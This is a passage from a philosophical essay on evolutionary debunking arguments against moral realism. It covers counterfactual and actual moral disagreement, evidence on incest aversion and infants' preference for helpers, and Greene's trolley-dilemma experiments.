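Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, relies on a different comparison. If my thermometer reads 70 degrees and yours reads 80, and I have no other reason to prefer mine, it would be arbitrary to trust it just because it is mine. Bogardus thinks the same is true if there is only one thermometer, but I learn that it could easily have read 80 when the room was no warmer. His argument has four steps:

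1. Selection favoured our moral faculty for producing adaptive beliefs, not for producing true ones.
2. So it is false that, if our species had evolved elsewhere or at another time and formed moral beliefs by the same method, those beliefs would have been true.
3. It is unclear whether we are in a better position to judge than the many versions of ourselves who could easily have existed and who disagree with us.
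4. So our moral beliefs do not amount to knowledge.

Bogardus's argument, unlike Mogensen's, requires that the disagreement could easily have happened. Mogensen says that he probably couldn't easily have belonged to a distantly related species, but he doesn't think this matters.

Bogardus also thinks his argument affects only some people. It works if all moral judgements depend on intermediate mental states, such as a feeling of disgust, because evolution could have given us different ones. It does not work against people who rely on divine revelation, or against rationalists who think we can see directly that some things are wrong, just as someone who sees that a sum is correct need not worry about a friend who gets it wrong. Bogardus argues that naturalists, who treat scientific methods as the only basic source of evidence, have trouble explaining how anyone could have such direct insight.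 He concludes that they must give up moral realism or accept a kind of rationalism that fits badly with the rest of their views.

This is too generous to rationalists. Darwin's bee people might also say they can just see that killing a brother is a duty. A rationalist has to say that they are mistaken and we are not, and it is hard to see what independent reason there could be for this. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, also denies that rational reflection about morality is independent of evolution.

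### Klenk's dilemma

Klenk grants, for the sake of argument, that people should lose confidence when they find that an epistemic peer disagrees with them. An epistemic peer is, roughly, someone in as good a position as you are to judge the question. Klenk uses a narrow definition, on which peers have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it, and a broad one, on which they are equally likely to be right.

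Some restriction of this kind is necessary if hypothetical disagreement is to count. Suppose two experts disagree and then find new evidence that settles the matter. One can always imagine a third expert who rejects that evidence, and a fourth who rejects whatever would answer the third. If all these imaginary experts counted, nobody would be justified in believing anything.

Klenk then argues that the debunker cannot, by imagining people who evolved differently from us, find a disagreement that should make us give up all our moral beliefs. If these people evolved only slightly differently, they will agree with us about basic morality, and if they evolved very differently, they will disagree with us but will not be our peers.

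Klenk calls a scenario nearby if the people in it resemble the members of some society on the ethnographic record. These people might disagree with us about many things, including food taboos, but realists only have to defend some basic moral beliefs. Klenk's examples are that survival and reproduction are at least somewhat good, that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, and that we have rights because we are reflective beings. He says that every known society accepts such platitudes, so people in nearby scenarios would too.

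This is a reasonable reply to Bogardus, whose argument requires the disagreement to be close. But the result follows partly from how nearby people are defined. If they must be like the people anthropologists have studied, they will share whatever beliefs all those people share. The third platitude also looks out of place. Klenk cites evidence that societies everywhere have rules about such matters as dividing resources and resolving conflicts, and that they admire bravery. A society could have such rules and admire bravery without believing that anyone has rights, let alone that people have rights because they can reflect.

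The platitudes that are probably universal have little content. The Montenegrin villager and the Londoner can agree that pain is usually bad and still disagree about whether to avenge an insulted sister. A realist who kept only the platitudes would have moral knowledge, but would not know the answers to most moral questions people argue about.

Mogensen can in any case ignore how remote a scenario is, so the more important question is whether creatures like the bee people could be our peers. On the narrow definition of a peer, Klenk says they could not, because their evidence differs from ours. Debunkers treat moral intuitions as evidence, and the bee people might feel a warm glow at the thought of sacrificing their children, while we do not. If they had exactly the same evidence and still disagreed with us, evolution would not explain why, and we might suspect that they meant something different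 by their moral words.

Klenk's reasoning disqualifies far too many people as peers. Two expert mathematicians might disagree about Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, because they have different hunches. By Klenk's reasoning, they would not be peers either. He accepts this but treats it as a problem for the narrow definition, not for his argument, so he also relies on the broad definition.

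Klenk tests that definition by inventing *Homo sapiens peregrinus*, "the strange man", a species that rejects every one of our moral platitudes. Its members don't think that pain is bad or that survival is good. Klenk argues that we have no reason to think they are as likely as we are to be right about morality. They may be excellent at physics, but that isn't evidence that they are right about morality, just as skill at chess doesn't qualify someone for an ethics committee. They may seem to rely on intuition as we do, but their results suggest that they use a different method. Similarly, if a friend says you owe $444 for a lunch that cost less than $100, you conclude that the friend is joking, not that the friend has done the same arithmetic and got a different answer.

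The lunch example works because you have independent reasons to think $444 is wrong. You saw the bill, or at least know roughly what lunch costs. With *peregrinus*, the only sign that something has gone wrong is that they reject the beliefs in dispute. Klenk says we have reasonable grounds for thinking that our platitudes are largely true. That may be so, but someone deciding how far to trust those platitudes can't use them to disqualify everyone who rejects them.

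Klenk also suggests that we should withdraw our trust because we know much less about these people than about ourselves. Mogensen has a good answer. If your room-mate suddenly denies that there is a third person at the table, you can reasonably suspect that he is hallucinating, partly because you know more about your own state of mind than about his. But we know why people who evolved differently disagree with us, and it is not because they were drunk, inattentive or ill. The more fully their ancestry explains their intuitions, the less reason we have to attribute the disagreement to a mistake on their part.

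A better version of Klenk's point is about meaning. If a species had a word that it never applied to anything we consider wrong, or for any of the reasons we would give, we would have little reason to translate it as "wrong". Without some agreement, there may be nothing to disagree about. This argument counts against disagreement over all the platitudes at once, but it doesn't rule out disagreement over any particular one.

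Unlike *peregrinus*, Darwin's bees disagree with us only in part. They have duties and presumably think it is good for the community to survive, but they disagree with us about killing brothers and daughters. Klenk admits that we might have to count people like this as peers, but he replies that only some of our beliefs would then be in doubt. Physicists disagree about some questions without giving anyone reason to doubt all of physics.

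A debunker could try to combine partial disagreements by imagining one species that rejects half our platitudes and another that rejects the other half. Klenk thinks this is unlikely to work, because values that evolve together depend on each other, and a species different enough to reject the first half would probably reject much of the second. He doesn't claim to have shown it is impossible, and says his overall case is not conclusive.

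Klenk's dilemma therefore works fairly well against the claim that counterfactual disagreement undermines all moral beliefs, but much less well against a local version of the argument, which targets only some of them. Beliefs about what we owe to brothers, children and strangers are the most likely to vary with a species' way of life, while the belief that pain is bad is probably among the least likely. If Mogensen is right about how to respond to a clash of intuitions, people should be less confident about family duties than they are, even if they can keep believing that pain is bad.

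### Explaining the disagreements people actually have

A debunker can appeal to actual disagreement among people instead of imagining species with different moral beliefs. Tersman (2015), in *Debunking and Disagreement*, asks whether debunking arguments and arguments from disagreement are independent or interact. They can interact, for example, when a realist gives a third-factor reply, which assumes a moral truth. If there is radical disagreement about that truth, the realist may not be entitled to assume it.

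In *Hope for the evolutionary debunker*, Folke Tersman and Olle Risberg (2022) combine the two challenges in a single argument. They do not rely on the epistemic premise that third-factor replies attack, namely that selection does not track moral truth. Instead, they examine what evolutionary accounts imply about why people often reach different moral beliefs.

The revenge case shows how such an argument could work. Suppose evolution gave everyone a moral sense that responds to local conditions, leading herders to approve of revenge and city-dwellers to condemn it, even when both reason well and know the facts. If there is a single objective answer, at most one group can be right, so the same moral sense, working normally, leads many people to a false belief. It would still lead the two groups to opposite beliefs about revenge even if, as a realist may say, survival is good and selection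 therefore pushed human values in roughly the right direction.

An earlier paper by the same philosophers, *A New Route from Moral Disagreement to Moral Skepticism* (Risberg and Tersman 2019), helps to explain why that would matter. It appeals to a condition on knowledge called adherence. Roughly, your belief meets this condition if you would still have held it in slightly different circumstances in which it was still true. If someone as careful and well informed as you rejects your belief because of where he grew up, you might easily have rejected it too, even if it is true.

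Risberg and Tersman introduced this condition because they think the usual argument from fundamental disagreement defeats itself. If people who discover such a disagreement ought to suspend judgement, then anyone who keeps disagreeing is reasoning badly, and a disagreement due to bad reasoning is not fundamental.

The combined argument requires evolution to explain the diversity of moral beliefs, but whether it does is open to question. *Disagreement and Doubts About Darwinian Debunking* uses the same diversity as evidence against debunkers. If moral norms vary so much between cultures and periods, evolution probably does not explain their content. Evolution may also not explain the capacity for moral judgement in the way debunkers need, because studies suggest that ordinary people treat moral judgements as less objective than debunkers assume.

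A debunker can answer that an evolved disposition may produce different results in different places, as Joyce's concept pill does. That is possible, but the explanation has to be specific, because "evolution made people flexible" would fit almost any pattern of agreement and disagreement, and culture would then explain most of the pattern. The argument also applies only to questions on which people disagree. A realist could stop claiming to know whether revenge is ever a duty and still claim to know that pain is bad.

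### Explaining disagreement away

The philosopher J. L. Mackie used actual disagreement to argue that there are no objective values, a stronger claim than that we can't know them. In *Ethics* (1977), he pointed out that moral codes vary greatly between societies and periods. Scientists disagree too, but because they have too little evidence about something that exists whatever they think. Mackie thought people disagree about morality because they live in different ways. People approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, he said, not the other way round. He thought this explained moral disagreement better than the idea that everyone perceives objective values but most people perceive them badly.

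Mackie considered the reply that everyone accepts a few very general principles, which lead to different rules in different circumstances. This is a version of the idea that morality has a generating principle. He thought the reply was only partly successful, since people often judge something wrong because of an immediate reaction to it rather than because it breaks a general principle.

The other main reply is to explain a moral disagreement in a way that is compatible with there being a right answer. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias call this a defusing explanation in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008). The disputants may have different factual beliefs, or one of them may be ignorant, irrational or biased by self-interest. Doris and Plakias doubt that such explanations cover every case. For example, they don't think self-interest explains why American Southerners and Northerners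 disagree about insults, since there is no obvious reason why quick retaliation would serve people's interests in one region and restraint would serve them in the other.

Simple arithmetic shows what a successful defusing explanation does. Suppose widespread moral disagreement has a probability of 0.3 if there are moral truths and 0.9 if there are none. The disagreement is then three times as likely if there are no moral truths. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities were equally likely should, after observing the disagreement, think there is a 75% chance that there are no moral truths.

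Now suppose we learn that people are so biased that disagreement would have a probability of 0.9 whether or not there are moral truths. The disagreement then favours neither possibility, and the person should go back to 50%. If there is only an even chance that people are this biased, and that chance doesn't depend on whether there are moral truths, the probability of disagreement given moral truths is halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, which is 0.6. The disagreement then favours there being no moral truths by only 0.9 to 0.6, or three to two.

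The bias can therefore weaken Mackie's argument without being shown to affect every dispute, but the person offering the explanation needs some evidence of bias. Saying that anyone who disagrees must be biased is not enough, because a realist could say that about any amount of disagreement. The bias must also be about equally likely whether or not there are moral truths. If it is more likely when there are none, discovering it is some evidence that there are none.

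The figure of 0.3 is also open to dispute. In *The Argument from Agreement* (2019), Hanno Sauer reverses Mackie's reasoning. He argues that if moral facts were independent of our minds, we should expect a lot of moral disagreement, but there is not very much, and this counts against realism. Someone who accepted this would assign disagreement a higher probability if there are moral truths than if there are none. A realist who explains away most disagreements as superficial therefore still has to explain the agreement underneath, and a debunker will say that evolution explains it.

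The numbers are hard to choose because we can't count disagreements in other worlds, some with moral truths and some without. The example is more useful for showing what kind of evidence would matter than how probable moral realism is.

### When the explanation covers both sides

Even if an evolutionary explanation stops disagreement from counting as evidence against moral truth, it does not thereby show which side is right. For that, it has to discredit one side more than the other. Mogensen gives the example of two people listening to a child play the violin. Her parent thinks she is talented, and the other listener thinks she is mediocre. If the parent's opinion comes from bias, the other listener can reasonably ignore it. But the bias must actually explain the opinion. If the listener learns that the parent, though generally biased, was not influenced by bias this time, it is much less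 clear that the listener can ignore the opinion.

In many moral disputes, the same kind of explanation applies to everyone's beliefs. A slave-owner has an obvious financial interest in believing that slavery is permissible, but an enslaved person has an even stronger interest in believing that it is not. If having an interest were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit both of these, although one of them is surely correct. Anyone who appeals to the views of people with nothing at stake, or to the fact that many societies have moved towards liberal values, has to explain those people's views as well.

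Evolutionary explanations are especially likely to apply to both sides of a moral disagreement. On the side-taking theory, for instance, moral judgement evolved to help bystanders choose the same side in a dispute, which would explain the judgements of people on every side. A realist who explains disagreement by an evolved bias that everyone shares may have answered Mackie, but has also given the debunker a premise about what causes moral beliefs. A bias strong enough to make people disagree whether or not there are moral truths would also cast doubt on the realist's own moral beliefs.

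It can also be hard to decide what counts as a bias. We call the violinist's parent biased because we can find out how well she plays in other ways, such as asking a stranger to listen to a recording. When the same parent says that his daughter's welfare matters more to him than a stranger's, and that it should, one philosopher will call this bias and another will say that he has recognised a special duty to his child. The evolutionary explanation of his feeling is the same either way.

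## Biological and developmental evidence that selection shaped moral beliefs

Debunkers usually take for granted the causal premise that natural selection explains our moral beliefs, and Vavova agrees with Kahane that the details of the evolutionary story hardly matter. Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, reply that nobody has shown that a suitable evolutionary story exists. An argument that merely assumes the causal premise shows only that realists might be in trouble.

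The claim that selection shaped morality can mean any of three things. The first is that selection gave people general social motives, such as love for their children and warmth towards anyone who helps them. The second, Joyce's view, is that it gave them a special capacity for moral judgement. The third, Street's view, is that it influenced which moral judgements they make.

The claim that selection shaped our motives is the easiest to establish, but neither Joyce nor Street can rely on it alone, because a mother can love her child without believing that mothers ought to. Joyce's argument needs selection to have produced a specifically moral capacity, because if his explanation covered every kind of norm, including norms about evidence, his scepticism would spread to the science he relies on. Street's argument needs selection to have greatly influenced the content of moral beliefs in general.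 Debunking only one belief requires evidence about that belief.

### Social motives in other primates

Primate mothers stay close to their young, groom and feed them, and risk their own safety to protect them (Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby, 2019, *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*). Mothers in many other species do not look after their young at all. Apes also return favours. We can reasonably infer that the human motives to care for children and return favours are very old and that selection produced them.

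Street used chimpanzees as evidence that animals feel that something is called for, but the behaviour of apes doesn't show that they think a favour ought to be returned. Dale (2022), in *The evolution of moral belief*, thinks it more likely that the ape simply likes whoever helped it. That would explain the same behaviour, and it's hard to see how an experiment on apes could distinguish between the two explanations.

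Mathematical models of altruism have a similar limitation. According to Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help a relative spreads when *rB* > *C*, where *C* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, *B* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings, *r* is ½. If I have one fewer child because I help my brother, and he has three more, then *rB* is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the tendency spreads. If he gains only 1.5, *rB* is 0.75 and the tendency does not spread.

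The rule therefore predicts rivalry within families as well as help. The Levys add that biologists define altruism by its effects on reproduction, so these models explain what animals do but not what they believe. If an animal already helps its brother, someone still has to explain what believing that it should help him would add.

### Growing up with a brother or sister

The best evidence that selection influenced a particular moral judgement concerns incest. Everyone carries some harmful genes that do damage only when a child inherits a copy from both parents. If a woman carries one, her brother has a 1 in 2 chance of carrying it too. Each carrier has a 1 in 2 chance of passing it on, so a child of theirs would have a 1 in 8 chance of inheriting two copies. Cosmides and colleagues cite a study of women who had children by a brother or father and also by unrelated men. The rate of death,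 severe mental disability and congenital disorders was 54% among the children fathered by relatives and 8.7% among those fathered by unrelated men.

Selection would therefore have favoured people who avoided sex with close relatives, but people cannot see who shares their genes. In 1891 Edvard Westermarck proposed that people lose sexual interest in anyone they grow up with. Some families in China and Taiwan used to adopt a young girl and raise her as a future wife for their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these marriages produced more divorces and fewer children than other marriages, most clearly when the couple had lived together during the first three years of life. Unrelated children who grew up together on Israeli kibbutzim very rarely married each other, though some researchers dispute that Westermarck's proposal explains this.

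These studies looked at whom people marry, while *Does morality have a biological basis?* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2003) looked at what people condemn. The researchers asked 186 students in California to rank 19 acts from least to most morally wrong. The acts included smoking dope, a husband killing his wife, consensual brother-sister sex, and brother-sister marriage. The researchers averaged each student's ranks for the two sibling acts and compared the result with how many years the student had lived with siblings before turning 18.

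| Students | Correlation between years together and condemnation |
|---|---|
| All with an opposite-sex sibling (112) | 0.29 |
| Men with a sister (46) | 0.40 |
| Women with a brother (66) | 0.23 |
| All with an opposite-sex sibling, allowing for genetic relatedness | 0.23 |
| All with an opposite-sex sibling, allowing for their parents' attitudes to sex (108) | 0.32 |
| Those whose opposite-sex siblings were all step or adoptive (13) | 0.61 |
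| Those with a same-sex sibling, counting years with that sibling (113) | 0.01 |

The comparison with same-sex siblings tests another possible explanation, that children in traditional families both live with their siblings for longer and learn stricter views about sex. If that were the reason, years spent with a same-sex sibling should predict condemnation as well as years spent with an opposite-sex sibling, but they did not predict it at all. Genetic relatedness also stopped predicting condemnation once the researchers controlled for years together. Students with step-siblings knew that they were not related, but this seems to have made no difference.

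The effect is modest, however. Years together explained about 11% of the variation in how harshly students judged incest. Students who had never lived with their opposite-sex siblings ranked it at 9.4 out of 19 on average, compared with 11.5 for those who had. Living together seems to add about two places to a ranking that other influences, probably including culture, had already put near the middle. With only 13 people, a correlation of 0.61 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

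Later results are mixed. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* (2016) found that years spent with a same-sex sibling affected disgust and moral judgement, but years with an opposite-sex sibling did not. That study was small too, but if its result is right, the traditional-family explanation is plausible again.

*Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* (2024) reports a survey that asked about 1,800 people whether incest had actually happened. Those who had lived more closely with their siblings were less likely to report it, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors, including disgust. This is weak evidence against Westermarck, because he thought closeness reduced incest by causing aversion. If he was right, controlling for disgust would hide the effect of closeness.

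Cofnas (2020), in *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?*, describes two problems in getting from an aversion to a moral rule. The aversion is to people one grew up with, but the rule is about siblings. And not wanting to do something is different from condemning other people who do it. Lieberman and colleagues suggest that people condemn others either because our ancestors lived mostly among relatives and so had a reason to interfere, or because people feel disgust on behalf of others, as they do when they watch someone eat something filthy. Both suggestions are speculative. Still, if the correlation is real, the aversion somehow affects people's moral judgements. Two students who disagree about how bad incest is may do so partly because one of them had a sister at home, which looks like a good case for local debunking.

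### What twin studies could show

The Levys say that explanations based on kin selection require moral beliefs to have a significant genetic basis. Twin studies can test for this because identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half. If identical twins are more alike in their moral views, genes probably contribute to those views. The Levys report that studies of whether moral and political attitudes are heritable have had mixed results. One study they cite tested moral foundations theory, which holds that morality rests on a few evolved concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty.

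Even consistent results would not settle whether selection shaped moral beliefs. Heritability measures how far genes explain the differences between people. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, and most people who have fewer lost one in an accident, so the number of legs a person has is hardly heritable, even though selection shaped legs. A moral tendency that everybody inherited would also show little heritability in a twin study. Conversely, genes might help explain why one twin pair is stricter than another even if selection never favoured strictness.

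### Infants and helpful puppets

Psychologists have looked for moral preferences in infants, who have had less time than adults to learn from their culture. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants too young to talk preferred a character that helped another to one that hindered it. In a 2011 study by Hamlin and Karen Wynn, a puppet tried to open a box with a toy inside. A second puppet helped it, and a third got in the way. Given a choice between the last two, 75% of the nine-month-olds reached for the helper.

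Other laboratories have had trouble repeating this. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried the box experiment twice and failed to reproduce the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the 2007 study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

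The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same experiment in many laboratories. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested hundreds of infants in dozens of laboratories, using a scene in which a character tries to climb a hill and is either helped or hindered. The infants' choices between helper and hinderer did not differ from chance. The researchers conclude that the preference for helpers is weaker than people thought, develops later, or does not exist.

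Hamlin's group has since found the preference with a different scene. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), 24 infants watched videos at home in which a bear dropped its ball and one rabbit gave it back while another ran off with it. When both rabbits then appeared on screen for 30 seconds, the infants looked at the helper for an average of 10.1 seconds and at the other rabbit for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

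The preference was fragile, though. In a second experiment, one of the rabbits acted out of character on the last of its five turns, and only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful one. When the odd act came first, there was no sign of a preference. Woo and colleagues also cite analyses that pool the published studies, including the failures, and still find that infants prefer helpers overall.

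For the hill scene, the ManyBabies result should count for more than the earlier studies because it comes from a much larger study in which many independent teams took part. Nobody has yet tested the ball scene on that scale. However, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), a review of ten years of the consortium's work, warns that current methods have limits that larger samples cannot remove.

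Even if the preference is real, it is better evidence for a social motive than for moral judgement. A baby who looks longer at the helpful rabbit may like it without thinking that the other rabbit did anything wrong. The preference may also be learned, since an eleven-month-old has had nearly a year of experience with people who hand things back.

### Whether people have a special moral sense

Joyce relies more on research with older children. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his students found that American children of about three distinguish moral rules from conventions. They think that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says, but that chewing gum in class is wrong only because there is a rule against it. If children everywhere drew this distinction at the same early age, that would be some evidence of an evolved moral sense.

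The Levys think later work undermines this. Richard Shweder found that people in India treated some matters of food, clothing and sex as moral, while Americans treated them as conventional. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found that Brazilians thought it immoral to have sex with a dead chicken before cooking it, whereas Americans thought it merely disgusting and odd. In another study, people's views of even whipping and slavery tended to depend on whether an authority allowed them. Some researchers found that children drew the distinction only in their late teens. Brain scans have not revealed a region that is active in all moral judgements and only in those.

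They also question why cooperation would need a mechanism of its own. Joyce thinks a moral conscience evolved to stop people from giving up long-term benefits for short-term ones. But someone who puts off storing food for the winter faces the same temptation, so by his reasoning people should have evolved a similar conscience about prudence and evidence. That would lead to the general scepticism he wants to avoid.

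Street could accept a general capacity for norms, since she rejects realism about all norms. But the Levys reply that such a capacity might well track the truth. For example, the belief that falling temperatures are a reason to expect bad weather helps you only if they really are a reason to expect it.

Dale accepts most of this criticism of Joyce, but notes that brain scans are a crude way to look for specialised mechanisms. The claim that selection produced a distinct moral sense currently has less support than either of the other two claims.

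### Whether selection shaped what people believe

The Levys suspect Street of choosing convenient examples of widespread judgements. Many people believe that racism is deplorable and that future generations matter, and neither belief obviously helps anyone reproduce. Some beliefs that would help people reproduce, such as that contraception is forbidden or that a man may kill his stepchildren, are rare. Street can say that culture and reflection have overridden evolved tendencies in these cases, but she then needs independent evidence that the tendencies exist.

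The speed of moral change is also hard for her to explain. Attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed enormously within a few centuries, sometimes within decades, which is far too fast for genetic evolution. The Levys also find only vague universal rules. Nearly every society restricts harm, but some allow people to harm outsiders, women or the disabled. Sensible people everywhere might work out a rule as vague as "do not harm people indiscriminately" for themselves, just as they work out that they should cover their heads in the sun.

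Dale defends a weaker version of the causal premise, that natural selection explains *most* of our moral beliefs *to a significant extent*. He adapts a model from the philosopher Chandra Sripada, in which people inherit a general ability to learn norms and a set of biases that make some norms more likely to catch on than others. These biases are mostly likes and dislikes, which have less content than the feelings Street describes, that something is called for. Culture shapes the specific norms, so one society might encourage marriage between cousins while another forbids marriage within the whole tribe.

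This model fits several facts better than Street's. Almost every known society has some rule against incest, but the rules differ in which relatives they cover. In a survey of 78 cultures, meat was by a clear margin the food most likely to be taboo, though the kind of meat varied. Meat carries more dangerous infections than most foods, so it makes sense that people evolved to find it disgusting readily.

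Dale proposes that people inherit a reluctance to hurt members of their own group, and that culture determines who counts as a member. He also rejects the comparison with covering one's head, because harming others often benefits the person who does it in the short term, and people might not give it up just by thinking about it. But villagers can notice that feuds are ruinous and punish people who start them, so the reluctance need not be innate.

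Dale says his model would be in trouble if some societies had taboos about food, sex and clothing while others had taboos about the colour teal and the hair in one's left eyebrow. This test is too easy, because people everywhere eat, have sex and wear clothes, and would probably make rules about these things even without an inherited bias. A proposed bias has to predict what the rules allow or forbid. Taboos on incest and meat pass this harder test, but they are a small part of morality and weak evidence about most of our moral beliefs.

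If selection did produce a collection of separate biases, that matters for the search for a generating principle as well as for debunking. Cosmides and colleagues argue that the mind contains many evolved systems for different social problems. For example, sharing food widely is beneficial when hunting success depends on luck, but not when it depends on effort. They conclude that a single principle is unlikely to systematise people's moral intuitions. This doesn't quite follow, since one rule could summarise the answers that several mechanisms give. They even compare moral diversity to the different orbits of Earth and Neptune, which a single Newtonian law explains. But their argument is still a good reason not to assume that such a rule exists.

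### Which facts the arguments depend on

Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, compares Street with the philosopher Michael Ruse, who argues that we might easily have evolved other values and so missed the moral truth. Termites have to eat one another's faeces to replace parasites they need for digestion, and Ruse says that if humans had evolved like them, our highest ethical demands would have been very strange. Street's argument does not need this claim, because even if evolution was bound to produce our values, a realist would still have to explain why those values match independent truths.

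The biologist Jeffrey Schloss doubts that termites could have had ethics. He thinks moral judgement could evolve only in an animal much like us, with high intelligence, an intensely social life and long-dependent young. Hopster points out that this reply to Ruse helps Street, because the more tightly biology constrains our moral beliefs, the more it influences them. That is right as long as the constraints apply to what people believe. Helpless infants might be necessary for a species to have a morality without determining whether it approves of revenge.

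Hopster also uses Ruse's point against third-factor replies. Even if survival is good, as Enoch assumes, cheating, stealing and free-riding can promote it, so we might have evolved to approve of them. Enoch's assumption does not show that our actual values are the right ones.

Hopster thinks realists do best to deny that evolution had much influence on our considered moral judgements. They can then sort those judgements into groups. Perhaps reflection led people to care about future generations, while selection gave them true beliefs about pain and false ones about other races. But Dale's weaker premise already allows for much of this. If selection supplied only biases, and other influences were there from the start, people may have begun reflecting with some sound beliefs. The best-supported version of the causal premise is therefore too weak for Street's argument.

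### If culture produced moral beliefs instead

Debunkers can make their argument without relying on natural selection. Street herself says that a similar dilemma could be built on any kind of causal influence. A realist who believes that people came to reject slavery because they grasped that it was wrong is making a historical claim, and Hopster suggests that debunkers should challenge that claim.

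Darwin thought that as small tribes joined into larger communities, people would extend their sympathies to the whole nation, and that only an artificial barrier would then stop them from including everyone. A debunker can explain this spread of moral concern to outsiders by evolved empathy, growing communities, better knowledge of other peoples and a norm of impartiality, without mentioning a moral truth. Hopster adds that the spread took a notoriously long time, which is hard to explain if people were grasping a truth. That argument seems weak to me, since people also took a very long time to accept that the Earth moves. Hopster admits that the question needs detailed historical work. The challenge applies only to realists who think that moral truths help to explain why people hold their moral beliefs.

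The Levys doubt that a cultural origin would discredit moral beliefs. Social learning has given us science and mathematics. People do not copy each other blindly, and they may prefer ideas that are consistent and well supported. Michael Huemer argues that people who are good at finding the truth also tend to gain influence, which they can use to spread what they have learned.

Engineers find out that a design was wrong when the bridge falls down, but it is not clear what would reveal a mistaken moral belief. Influential people also have their own interests, and for centuries many of them owned slaves. A cultural explanation of a moral belief can undermine it just as much as a genetic one. If the descendants of herders value revenge because their grandparents needed a fearsome reputation, nothing in that history suggests that anyone checked whether revenge was right. But if people gave up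 slavery partly because they heard what enslaved people said about it, their change of mind was at least partly a response to what slavery was like.

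## Experiments used to discredit particular moral intuitions

Natural selection probably influenced some moral beliefs much more than others. This is a problem for Street, who wants a conclusion about all of them, but it helps anyone who wants to discredit only a few. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer have tried to discredit the belief that it is wrong to kill one person to save several. Their argument is the best-known local debunking argument, and it draws on a long series of experiments.

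### The trolley experiments

In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can save them by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, you are on a bridge over the track beside a very large stranger, and you can save the five only by pushing him off so that his body stops the trolley. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the stranger, although in both cases one person dies and five live.

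Philosophers have had trouble finding a principle that justifies the difference. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, whereas the man on the side track is merely in the way. But in a third version, the loop dilemma, the side track leads back to the main one, so the trolley would still kill the five if the one man's body did not stop it. Diverting the trolley therefore also uses him as a means, yet most people accept it.

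Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, looked for a psychological cause rather than a justification. They suspected that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes an emotional reaction that the thought of flipping a switch does not. To test this, they divided a set of moral dilemmas into "personal" and "impersonal" ones. A dilemma was personal if it involved seriously injuring a particular person or group by some means other than deflecting an existing threat. Taking one person's organs to save five others was personal, and keeping the money from a lost wallet was impersonal.

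Nine people answered these dilemmas in a brain scanner, and another nine did in a second experiment. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier research had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. People also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to condemn one, averaging 6.8 seconds compared with 5.0. Greene's group thought those who approved had to overcome their emotions first.

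Greene later developed a dual-process theory of moral judgement. According to this theory, automatic emotional reactions produce characteristically deontological judgements, such as that pushing the stranger is wrong even though it saves more people. Slower, controlled reasoning produces characteristically utilitarian judgements, such as that five lives outweigh one.

The response times turned out to be misleading because some of the personal dilemmas were easy. One asked whether an architect may push an unpleasant boss off a building, and nearly everyone quickly said no. Suppose 20 people each consider a hard case and an easy one. Each person takes 7 seconds to answer the hard case, which half approve and half condemn, and 4 seconds to answer the easy case, which all condemn. Approvals then average 7 seconds and condemnations 5, even though people took just as long to condemn the hard case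 as to approve it.

When Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found no difference in response times for the dilemmas that actually set saving lives against another moral consideration. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepts this but argues that better evidence now supports the theory. Giving people a simultaneous second task slowed their utilitarian judgements but not their deontological ones. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion, made about five times as many utilitarian judgements as other people.

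Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, finds difficulties here too. The theory also predicts that the second task should make utilitarian judgements rarer, but it did not, and the patients had damage to an area linked to reasoning as well. In one of Greene's own studies, activity in the posterior cingulate, an area linked to emotion, was associated with *approving* of personal harms. Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the original dilemmas, and most of them thought that only 5 of the 19 personal ones offered a choice between a deontological and a utilitarian option. Berker still thinks that something like the dual-process theory may well be true. That seems fair, though the theory is much less tidy than it looked in 2001.

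### The same dilemmas around the world

The evidence that people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently is much stronger. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 people through a website about self-driving cars. In every country, people accepted the sacrifice most often in the switch dilemma and least often in the footbridge dilemma, with the loop dilemma in between. *Tapped out or barely tapped* reports a smaller test with workers on Mechanical Turk, an online platform that many psychologists use.

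| People who accepted the sacrifice | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors, average of 42 countries | 81% | 72% | 51% |
| Standard sample of online workers | 74% | – | 26% |
| Online workers new to such studies | 83% | – | 22% |

The website's figure for the footbridge is surprisingly high. This may be because the site attracted an unusual crowd, about a third of them young, college-educated men. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that people have become more willing to accept such sacrifices over the last few decades.

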